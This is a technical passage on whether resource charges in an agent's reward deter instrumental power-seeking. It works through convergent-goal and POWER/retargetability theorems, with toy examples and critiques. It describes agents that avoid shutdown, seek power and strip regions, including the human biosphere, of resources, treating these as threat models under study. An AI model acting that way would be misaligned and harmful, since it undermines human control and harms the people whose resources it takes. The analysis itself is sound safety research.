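Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same leftover term from the opposite point of view. When an episode stops after N steps, shaping changes the agent's total by γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can influence the first term by choosing where to finish. In his example, one final state pays 100 and has a potential of 10, while another pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the second state more attractive whenever γ is above 10/99. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

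Grześ treats the potential left over at the end of a task as an error to remove, but in an undiscounted task this unrefunded part of the deposit is the only part that deters anything. Setting the final potential to zero amounts to refunding every deposit when the task ends, so the charge would have no effect on the optimal policy.

### Gross and net charges

The deposit is an example of a net charge, which applies to the units an agent gains minus those it returns or produces. A gross charge applies to every unit gained, with no credits. Under a gross charge, an agent that borrows the same tool on ten days is charged ten times, even though it never has more than one tool. A net charge avoids this, but the designer has to decide which events earn a credit, and some choices make the charge ineffective.

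If an agent earns a credit whenever its stock falls, it also earns one for consumption. An agent that buys five litres of fuel and burns them ends with the stock it started with, so without discounting, the credit cancels the charge. The agent could also earn reward by burning fuel that it had at the start. At 2 points per litre, burning ten litres for no reason earns 20 points. The designer can prevent this by giving credit only for fuel that the agent hands back in usable form.

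Credit for production is worse, because it can turn the charge into a reward for acquisition. Imagine an agent whose task requires no energy. It can draw 20 units of energy from the grid to make a solar panel, which then feeds one unit per step back into the grid for 50 steps. Under a net charge of λ per unit of energy, and without discounting, the agent loses 20λ of reward making the panel and receives 50λ from its output, a net gain of 30λ. Without the charge, it would have no reason to make the panel. The gain grows with the charge, from 30 points at λ = 1 to 300 at λ = 10.

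Raising the price therefore gives the agent more reason to make panels. If every further panel has the same costs and output, the agent keeps making them until it runs out of sunlight or space. The result also depends on the discount factor γ, because the cost comes before the output. At γ = 0.99 the profit is 19.1λ, but at γ = 0.9 there is a loss of 11.0λ, so the agent doesn't make the panel. The price doesn't affect whether the panel is worth making in either case. Under a gross charge, the agent would pay at least 20λ and receive nothing, so it wouldn't make the panel at any positive price.

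The solar panels could satisfy a designer who cares only about the net drain on the grid, but they would not satisfy one who wanted the agent to control less equipment.

The problem in both examples is that the agent can earn credits without a matching charge, much as the bicycle could earn a reward for approaching the goal without a penalty for retreating. An agent that received a deposit for every bottle it returned, including bottles it found in the street, would have a reason to collect bottles. One repair is to refund only units for which the agent was charged, and to refund them at the rate it was charged. Without the second condition, if a designer raises λ from 1 to 3 and gives refunds at the new rate, the agent gains 2 points on every unit it bought before the rise, so an agent that foresaw the rise would stock up. The classical theorem doesn't cover this case because, as *A Unified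 Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains, it requires a potential that stays fixed during learning. Under both conditions, the refunds can never exceed the charges, so the agent can't profit from the charge alone.

The table assumes that the agent can release units freely and that the charge counts every unit it should.

| Charge | What it deters | What it leaves untouched |
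|---|---|---|
| Purchase charge of λ, without refund (gross) | Acquiring units whose discounted lifetime earnings are at most λ | Units the agent already has; lasting units that earn anything at all, if γ is close enough to 1 or only average reward counts |
| Holding charge of r per step | Keeping units that earn less than r per step, at any γ and under average reward | Brief use of many units, if they earn enough in that time |
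| Use charge | Consuming units for a benefit smaller than the charge | Stockpiles for emergencies; resources that use doesn't consume |
| Refundable deposit of λ (net) | The same as a holding charge of λ(1 − γ) on the next step's stock | Almost everything as γ approaches 1; in an undiscounted task, any stock that the agent releases before the end |
| Net charge with credit for production | Acquiring units that cost more of the resource than they produce, after discounting | Acquiring units that produce more than they cost, which it rewards |

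## Theorems in which free resources can never hurt

Every charge in the table makes resources costly to the agent, but several formal results about resources assume they are free, and their proofs depend on this assumption. The simplest is a dominance argument. Suppose an extra resource lets an agent follow new plans without removing or worsening any of its old ones. The agent can still follow its best old plan, so having the resource is at least as good as lacking it, whatever the agent's goal.

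*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the argument as an inequality. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to the agent at first, Π₂ a set that contains all of Π₁ and perhaps more, and V(π) the expected value of a policy π. Then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

where "sup", short for supremum, is the highest value that the policies in a set reach or come arbitrarily close to. The two sides can be equal, as when the resource is a key that fits no door. The inequality has a condition, which is that existing options "retain their values and remain available without additional cost". The paper adds that real acquisition may take time, change the environment or provoke responses, and that these effects belong in the calculation.

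A charge for acquiring a resource violates the condition, so acquiring the resource can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 6 points, and a tool with a charge of 2 points would make possible another plan worth 7. After acquiring the tool, the agent can choose between totals of 4 and 5, so it has more plans but a worse best result. The inequality still applies to the offer of the tool, which can't leave the agent worse off because the agent can decline and keep its 6 points.

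### Free information

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns information, which is also a resource. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

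The proof compares two ways of choosing an act a when the observation could have several results E:

Σ P(E) × max V(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × V(a | E)

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the left side as an average of maxima and the right side as the maximum of an average, so the left side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever the agent observes.

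Suppose the delivery robot can take a north road or a south road. Exactly one is open, and the probability that it is the north road is 0.6. A delivery is worth 10 points. Without more information, the robot goes north and expects 6 points. A traffic report that is always right raises this to 10, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time raises it to 8. A report that is right only 55 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the robot would go north whatever it heard.

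Good justified making an observation "provided that the cost is negligible". When there is a charge, the robot has an ordinary choke price for each report: it buys the perfect report at any price below 4, the 80 per cent report at any price below 2, and the poor one at no positive price.

The robot also has to be free to ignore what it learns. If it had to follow the 55 per cent report, it would expect only 5.5 points, less than it expects with no report. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that consider several probability distributions and judge each plan by its worst expected value. Free information can't reduce the value such an agent can guarantee itself if the agent may ignore the signal, but it can if the agent must act on it.

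Even the theorem for ordinary agents has exceptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions, including that the agent's acts don't alter the probabilities of the states they depend on, and cites Hirshleifer's 1971 result that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false and that looking first is rational only when it makes the agent's act depend on the answer to a question. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography, but reading a free plot summary that reveals the villain would make the novel less enjoyable and lead the reader to prefer the biography. A resource charge similarly makes all of an agent's old plans worth less once the agent has incurred it.

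### Power over outcomes

Tarsney turns the option argument into propositions about power. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, a list of probabilities for the outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximizes expected utility, but nobody knows its goals, so Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, leave out no range of utility functions, and give zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally.

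Suppose such an agent chooses between two positions, one of which offers every lottery that the other does and some more. The agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries (Proposition 1), but isn't certain to, because the extra lotteries may be useless for its particular goal. If the larger set of lotteries extends past the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1 (Proposition 2). This is because the larger set then contains a lottery that improves on the best one in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

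Propositions 3 and 4 let outcomes swap labels, so the power to bring about one outcome counts as much as the power to bring about another. If one set contains a relabelled copy of a second, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. If the first set also extends past the copy in every direction, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it.

According to Proposition 5, no ranking that covers every pair of positions can predict choices in this way. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally would prefer the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants one outcome and cares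 nothing for the rest would prefer the second, because it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could widen an agent's options in every direction, so Proposition 2 would apply to them. He admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization", because it assumes that the resource helps with every goal. He also says that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, so real options will rarely if ever satisfy the conditions of Propositions 1 and 2.

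None of the five propositions contains a term for cost. Gallow had criticized a similar notion of power on the grounds that cost-free abilities are never bad to have "just in virtue of the meaning of 'cost-free'". Tarsney replies that his results also bear on agents that face costs, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some cost or risk to reach it. For example, if that position is worth 0.9, the weaker one 0.6 and failure 0, the agent will accept any risk of failure below one third. How much cost the agent will accept depends on these values, which the propositions do not specify.

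In Tarsney's framework, utility depends only on outcomes, so a charge would have to be part of the outcome. "Parcel delivered, no units charged" and "parcel delivered, three units charged" would be different outcomes. If acquisition always brings a charge, an agent that acquires can't reach any uncharged outcome, so neither set of lotteries contains the other and Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. Swapping labels could still put a copy of one set inside the other, but Propositions 3 and 4 are about random agents, which are as likely to favour charged outcomes as uncharged ones. An agent whose designer has made every charged outcome worse by λ per unit is not random in this sense.

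Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most agents would find it tempting unless they already had very good prospects or the costs were very high. His utilities lie between 0 and 1, so even absolute power can add at most 1 to the task reward, and a total resource cost above 1 is enough to deter an agent from seeking it.

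### Cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly. Their universe consists of n regions, each in one of finitely many states, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there. Actions can consume or produce resources, which can be machines or techniques as well as energy or matter. The model can represent space travel as a set of regions the agent can't affect until it has spent the right resources.

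When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions in their final states:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the strategy with the highest total. Its actions in one region affect the others only through the pool of resources. If U_h is the same for every state of a region h, the agent is indifferent to h, and anything it does there is purely instrumental. If people live in h, the question is whether the agent will leave them alone.

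A null action is one that produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that never reduces the agent's resources and at some point adds to them, though the agent may first need to lend the region some resources. The paper's example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and later returns it. A free lunch doesn't require the loan. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves unused.

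By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to h, and h contains a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in h. This means only that taking the lunch does no harm, not that the agent will take it. If the extra resources are of no use elsewhere, taking and refusing them are equally good, so any positive charge, even a billionth of a point, makes the agent refuse them.

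Theorem 2 deals with useful resources. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get outside h without any resources from h. Let b be a plan for the other regions that uses resources from a compatible cheap lunch in h. If the agent is indifferent to h and

U(b) > u

then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in h. An agent that took nothing from h could get at most u outside it.

Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about h. Let Δu_h be the largest difference in utility between any two states of h. If

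U(b) > u + Δu_h

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in h. The worst that the lunch can do is to move h from its best state to its worst, which loses Δu_h, and the gain elsewhere is larger than that. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the proofs, names this result the "defection threshold".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. They intended the model to make Omohundro's claim precise. They also include an exception that is relevant to a resource cost, which is that an agent will refrain from such actions only if its utility function for the region "strongly disincentivizes those actions".

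### The Bit Universe

A toy world illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of m bits, each 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end, where each region has a weight of zero or more.

For example, an agent's home region and a second region, h, might each contain four bits, all 0. The agent gets 1 point for each home bit set to 1 and nothing for bits in h. Using only its home region, it can burn two bits and set the other two to 1, for 2 points. If it burns all four bits in h, it can set all four home bits to 1, for 4 points. Here u = 2 and U(b) = 4, so Theorem 2 applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the regions other than h contain at least m zeros, every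 optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one.

If the agent also values 1s in h, it sets some bits there to 1 and burns others, and at most one bit stays 0. The paper's conclusion that the agent does not leave h alone "whatever [its] values are" holds for the values the toy model allows, which are all weights on 1s. A charge is a different kind of value, because it makes h worth most when the agent takes nothing from it.

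The Xs in h show how many bits the agent has burned, so a charge can deduct λ for each one. In the example, burning all four bits now gives 4 − 4λ points, burning two (and one at home) gives 3 − 2λ, and burning none gives 2. The agent burns all four if λ is below 0.5 and none if it is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because Δu_h is 4λ and the condition 4 > 2 + 4λ holds exactly when λ is below 0.5.

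The match disappears if three of the home bits are already 1. The agent can then get 3 points without h, or 4 by burning one bit in h, so it burns that bit whenever λ is below 1. Theorem 3 still uses a Δu_h of 4λ, so its condition, 4 > 3 + 4λ, holds only when λ is below 0.25.

### A charge per unit in Theorem 3

The same step works for any region. Let the state of h record k, the number of units the agent has ever extracted, up to a maximum of K, and set

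U_h = −λk

The best state of h is worth 0 and the worst is worth −λK, so Δu_h = λK. By Theorem 3, every optimal strategy extracts something from h if

U(b) − u > λK

In words, the agent still extracts resources if the best plan that uses them beats the best plan without them by more than the charge for the whole stock. (Because the record never goes down, this is a purchase charge without refunds.)

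This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Theorem 3 covers every way of valuing the states of h, so its proof has to allow for the largest possible loss there, which is the charge on all K units. An agent whose plan requires k units is charged only λk. With a linear charge, the same proof works with λk in place of λK and shows that the plan beats taking nothing whenever U(b) − u > λk. Dividing by k gives a comparison between the average gain per unit and the price λ, so the exact threshold is the choke price.

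The thresholds can be far apart. Suppose h holds ten units, and k of them give the agent a utility of 100 × (1 − exp(−0.5k)) elsewhere, as in the running example. All ten are worth 99.3 points and zero units are worth nothing, so the condition of Theorem 3 holds at any price below 9.93. Units are whole, so the choke price is the value of the first unit, 39.3.

| Price λ | Charge on all ten units | Does the condition of Theorem 3 hold? | Units the agent takes |
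|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | Yes | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | No | 3 |
| 40 | 400 | No | 0 |

When the condition holds, the agent takes at least one unit, but the theorem doesn't determine how many. When even the best plan gains less than λK, the agent may take nothing or part of the stock, but not all of it, because the charge on the whole stock would exceed the gain.

The condition is also harder to meet when the region holds more resources. If h held a million units instead of ten, Theorem 3 would apply only at prices below 0.0001. At a price of 10, the agent would still take three units. So if the condition fails for a region the size of a planet, a designer can infer very little about whether an agent with a modest task will leave the region alone.

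### Would extraction costs protect the biosphere?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss a different cost, the effort of extracting the resources. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, summarizes their result that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are worth more than the cost of extracting them.

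The authors doubt that this proviso would protect the part of the world where people live. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. People already obtain a surplus of resources from the biosphere, so anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to ignore it has to explain why the machine would find it too costly. They add that richer supplies in space are not enough of a reason to expect this, because the agent could take both.

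Rough arithmetic supports them on energy. Suppose a square metre of solar equipment takes 10⁹ joules to make and captures a fifth of the sunlight. It yields 2 million joules a day, so it recovers the energy used to make it in 500 days. It takes another 50 days to yield as much energy as the living matter it displaced contained. These initial losses would not deter a patient agent with a use for the energy.

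The argument about space is less secure. The model defines a cheap lunch as one that must use resources the main plan leaves idle. While machines are scarce and more productive in the asteroid belt, sending them to Earth has an opportunity cost, and the agent may do better by leaving Earth until later. Earth loses this protection once the agent has machines to spare, which it can expect to have if machines can make more machines. The argument also measures benefits in joules, while the agent values outcomes by utility. An agent that has finished its task, or has all the energy it can use, gains nothing from another joule, so even a small extraction cost will stop it from acquiring more.

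A deliberate charge differs from an extraction cost because the designer can set it as high as necessary. An agent never takes units whose total charge is larger than everything it could gain, so it takes at most

(U_max − u)/λ

units, where U_max is the most that it could get outside the region with unlimited resources. Suppose a task is worth at most 100 points, the agent gets nothing without land, and the charge is 10⁻¹² points per square metre. The agent could still take 100 trillion square metres, about two thirds of the Earth's land. A charge of 0.0001 points limits it to one square kilometre. To make it take none, the charge has to reach the choke price. The bound doesn't apply to an agent like the paperclip maximizer, whose utility grows in proportion to its resources and so has no U_max. The authors' doubts about extraction costs therefore don't carry over to a charge that is high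 enough, though they do carry over to one that is too low.

### What the model leaves out

The agent in this model knows exactly what each of its actions will do. Adding chance alone would not change much, since the option inequality already uses expected values and an agent could compare expected gains with λk in the same way. Ignorance matters more, because an agent that overestimates what a resource will do for it may acquire the resource when λk exceeds the actual gain, and one that has missed a use for the resource may decline it when the gain exceeds λk.

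Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognize that no real program can search every strategy. If a perfect maximizer would strip a region of resources, they expect a sufficiently powerful approximate one to do the same if it could work out how. But they say the model is not suited to finding the conditions under which a particular limited agent would start doing this. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, so it can only crudely represent the agent's own destruction or improvement.

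Tarsney objects that results which rely on a particular structure, such as separate regions with set rules for producing resources, give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. A commenter on the *Walkthrough* similarly argued that nobody can prove instrumental convergence as a mathematical fact, only build toy models in which it occurs and test how sensitive the result is to changes in the model. The commenter expected it to occur in a wide class of such models. Charging for resources is one change to test. Theorem 1 fails at any positive price, while the conclusion of Theorem 2 holds up to the choke price.

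The model treats other agents only as part of the environment, and the agent can predict their reactions. People who defend their resources make them harder to take, and the paper accepts that an agent will trade with people as long as trade brings it more than force would. If the agent became strong enough to get far more by force, the paper expects it to stop trading. A linear resource cost does not prevent this when trade and force bring in the same number of units, because it deducts the same amount either way.

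## Theorems that count reward functions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an agent with a given utility function does. Turner and colleagues instead fixed the environment and showed that, in a wide class of environments, keeping options open is optimal for at least half of reward functions. Their theorems contain no separate term for a resource cost, and adding one correctly takes care.

### Power as an average

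In the main example, an agent stands at a junction. If it turns right, it enters a room with two spots and can stay in either of them forever. If it turns left, it enters a room where it can stay in one spot and can visit the other but must then come back. A third action shuts it down permanently.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they draw reward functions at random, find the value V*(s) of the best policy for each one, and take the average. They also make two corrections. They subtract the reward of s itself, because the agent is already there, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. They write the resulting quantity in capitals:

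POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward forever. A spot in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can stay in the better of the two spots, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. The resting spot in the left-hand room has a POWER of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1, because the agent can collect the other spot's reward only on alternate steps.

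Including a penalty in the reward lowers POWER directly. If a designer deducts c points for every step in the right-hand room, POWER there falls to 2/3 − c, which is less than the shutdown state's POWER once c exceeds 1/6.

POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every draw rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In a counterexample with uniform draws and γ approaching 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, because going through that state is a detour for most reward functions. The other action leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The two measures can differ because POWER is an average, which a few large gains can raise, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is optimal.

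### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements to avoid relying on one distribution. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we get by reassigning its values among the states. With three states and the values 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members.

In their theorems, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second, so an exact tie counts. Every member of an orbit has the same weight in this count, although the paper notes that some may be more likely than others in practice.

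The proofs pair up reward functions. In the example, the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side, so once we relabel some states, the agent can do on the right everything it could do on the left. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours right, so no orbit has more reward functions favouring left than right. The right-hand side also has an extra option, since the agent can stay in either spot, so in some orbits more reward functions favour right than left.

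When one set of options contains an exact copy of a smaller set, two results hold at every discount factor. States with more options tend to have more POWER, and actions that lead to more options tend to be optimal, as long as the agent can't reach the states in question by another route. Exact copies are rare outside small examples, but for agents that maximize average reward, only the long-run patterns of behaviour have to match.

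A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, allows only one long-run pattern. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the terminal state. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. In their example, moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. Models of AI agents often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so the same reasoning applies to avoiding shutdown.

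A one-off charge does not affect average reward, so only a recurring charge, such as a holding charge, can change these last results.

### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the count to agents that don't maximize reward. It also proves that the majorities can be much larger than half.

One example reduces Pac-Man to three final outcomes, death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, two give the 10 to death and four give it to a fruit, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives in four cases out of six.

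The general idea is retargetability. A decision rule takes a setting, such as a utility function, and gives a probability for each outcome. The rule is retargetable from death to survival if some permutation turns every setting favouring death into one favouring survival. In Pac-Man, swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple does this.

A rule is n-fold retargetable if n permutations each turn every setting that favours death into one that favours survival, and they never produce the same new setting twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour survival as settings that favour death. Survival therefore does at least as well as death in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. Pac-Man has two fruits, so the share is at least two thirds. If one direction leads to 500 times as many options as another, it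 is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

The result covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. One such rule is satisficing, in which the agent picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Another is choosing the worst outcome. An agent that does this also survives in four cases out of six, because two of the three outcomes are fruits and only one is death. But an agent that always chooses death, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable.

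### The charge that moves with the reward

Suppose that Pac-Man needs a resource to stay alive, and the designer deducts λ from the utility of both fruits. The theorem might seem to apply directly to the resulting utility function.

With λ = 6, utilities of 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple become 10, −1 and −6. These also have six arrangements, and survival is still optimal in four. With a charge of a million, the utilities become 10, −999,995 and −1,000,000, and survival is again optimal in four. It seems that no charge could change this count.

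The mistake is to permute the charge along with the task reward. Survival wins only when a fruit gets the 10, the one number without a deduction, and death then gets a number that includes one. These arrangements describe agents that are charged for dying and get one fruit without a charge, the reverse of what the designer set up. The theorem is still true, but it gives no information about a charge that always applies to acquisition.

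The theorem applies to rules that depend only on expected utilities. A rule that deducts λ from the fruits, whatever the task utilities are, also depends on which outcomes are fruits, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Holding the charge still

To test a charge on acquisition, we should permute only the task utilities and leave the charge on the fruits. Each row below covers two of the six permutations, since the two fruits can swap places.

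| Task utility of death | Best total from a fruit | When survival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 − λ | Never |
| 5 | 10 − λ | λ below 5 |
| 0 | 10 − λ | λ below 10 |

Survival wins in four of the six permutations when there is no charge or when λ is below 5. It wins in two when λ is between 5 and 10, and in none when λ is above 10. At exactly 5 or 10, two of the permutations are ties.

These numbers follow from a rule that holds for one free outcome and any number of charged ones. The share of the orbit that favours acquisition equals the share of outcomes whose task utility is more than λ below the best. This is because the free outcome receives each task utility equally often across the permutations, and the agent chooses a charged outcome exactly when the best one beats the free outcome by more than λ.

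Retargetability over all possible utilities fails at any positive charge. With λ = 1 and utilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, for instance, none of the six permutations makes the agent choose a fruit over death.

Retargetability survives if we consider only utility functions in which every gap between two utilities is larger than λ. Suppose such an agent chooses death. Death must then have the highest task utility, because a fruit with a higher one would be better by more than λ. If we swap death's utility with that of either fruit, the fruit becomes better by more than λ, and the agent survives. The two swaps always give different results, so the rule is twofold retargetable and survival wins in two thirds of each orbit. (For an agent that maximizes, it is enough that the best utility is more than λ above the second best.)

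So the theorem still applies to agents with strong preferences between outcomes, but not to agents that are nearly indifferent. The scale problem arises here too, because multiplying every task utility by a hundred can move an agent from the second group to the first.

The same charge affects other decision rules differently. Without the charge, a satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 survives for certain in two of the six permutations and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. With λ = 3, a fruit worth 5 no longer qualifies, so the satisficer survives for certain in two permutations, dies for certain in two and has an even chance in two. A maximizer's choices don't change until λ reaches 5. The charge makes the fruits more attractive to an agent that seeks the worst outcome, and when λ is above 5, that agent chooses a fruit in all six permutations.

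### Many charged options against a free one

The Pac-Man example has only two fruits, but money or computing power could make thousands of outcomes available. To test whether enough options can always outweigh a penalty, suppose an agent chooses between one option with no penalty and n options that each carry a penalty of λ. The task rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent knows all of them.

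These draws are a special case of the orbit theorems. When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. Any result that holds for most members of the orbit therefore holds for the distribution itself. Without a charge, the n options include the best one with probability n/(n + 1), which matches the bound for n-fold retargetability.

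If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and λ is no more than 1, the agent picks a charged option with probability

n/(n + 1) − λ + λⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

As n grows, this approaches 1 − λ. With many charged options, the best is almost certainly worth nearly 1 before the charge and nearly 1 − λ after it. The free option beats that with probability λ. Adding more charged options can't raise the probability of acquiring the resource above 1 − λ, because no option can be worth more than 1. If λ is above one half, the agent is more likely than not to refuse the resource, however many options it would bring.

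Even a small resource cost (λ = 0.1) on each of the 500 options reduces the odds in favour of acquisition from 500:1 to about 9:1, and adding more options hardly improves them.

The answer changes if rewards have no upper limit. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which large values are rare but always possible. The probability of picking a charged option is then

1 − e^λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−λ))ⁿ⁺¹]/(n + 1)

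which approaches 1 for any fixed λ. The average value of the best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That comes to about 2.8 for nine draws and 5.2 for 99, and it grows without limit. In both charged columns of the table, the charge equals the average reward of a single option.

| Charged options | No charge | Uniform rewards, λ = 0.5 | Exponential rewards, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
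| 9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Limit as n grows | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The number of options needed to overcome the charge rises quickly as the charge grows, though. In the exponential case, the agent needs 4 charged options at λ = 1, 32 at λ = 3 and 237 at λ = 5 to be more likely than not to acquire. When there are many options, a charge of λ has about the same effect as dividing the number of charged options by e^λ.

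So far, the agent has faced the same charge whichever option it picked, as if one unit of the resource made all of them available. A linear charge rises with the number of units, so it matters how many options each unit adds. In a game from Gallow, an agent can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Without a charge, an agent with random desires almost always waits on the first day, because it compares one prize with the best of all the later ones.

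Suppose that each day of waiting uses one unit of a resource, and each unit lowers the reward by 1. With exponential prizes and no limit on the number of days, the agent waits on the first day with a probability of only about 0.26, not much more than the 0.18 for a single later prize. If each unit lowers the reward by 0.1 instead, the probability is about 0.90. The probability stays below 1 because each later prize is another draw but takes one more unit to reach.

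Each further unit may instead double the number of options, as when every new component combines with all the old ones. The charge for each unit has the effect of dividing that number by e^λ. Given enough available units, the agent therefore becomes almost certain to acquire whenever λ is below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Above that value, the charge grows faster than the benefit of the extra options.

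Both distributions assume the rewards are independent, which makes each new option as valuable as it could reasonably be. If the new options are similar to the old ones, the agent gains less from them and a smaller charge will deter it.

### From a count to a particular agent

Thorstad argues that such counts reveal little about how any given agent will behave, because an agent maximizes its own values rather than permutations of them. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail (−150) and murder (−500) were also options, most permutations would favour a crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of an AI system that learns values reasonably well and has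 had reasonable training.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only when we have no other information about it, and we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. But they reply that the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. On this view, the count measures how many ways a design can go wrong, but the probability that it goes wrong depends on how the agent comes to have its reward function.

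A designer who knows both the charge and the task reward doesn't need to count reward functions, because the choke price determines what the agent does. If the designer knows the charge but not the task reward, the relevant count is the one that keeps the charge fixed. The count that moves the charge between states is still useful to someone who isn't confident that a trained agent would connect the charge with the right states.

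People had suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face low costs in acquiring resources and so would be more willing to pursue them. Gallow replies that a cost is simply something the agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. By the same reasoning, a designer who successfully adds a resource cost to the reward has given the agent a desire that a random draw of desires would be unlikely to produce.

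Gallow also criticizes formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, for assuming "small world" decisions, in which the same outcome can follow from different acts. An agent in such a decision can't care how it reached an outcome, so it couldn't, for example, prefer to keep calculating digits of π over taking a break to gather resources. This would rule out a resource cost from the start, but the criticism doesn't fit the Pac-Man example, where no final outcome can follow from both moves. There, a fruit's utility can include the cost of reaching it, and that cost loses its meaning only when someone permutes the utilities.

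Thorstad's other challenge to the counting method is a case he calls Dreamland. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

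Thorstad sees a dilemma. Either the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, and there is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and the number of states on each side is a poor guide to its choice. He leans towards the second answer. The same point affects the calculations that include a charge. A thousand ways of spending extra money count as a thousand options only if the agent values them independently. If it values them all equally, they add no more to its best result than a single option would, and a charge that deters it from acquiring one also deters it from acquiring the rest.

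### Options, shutdown and resources

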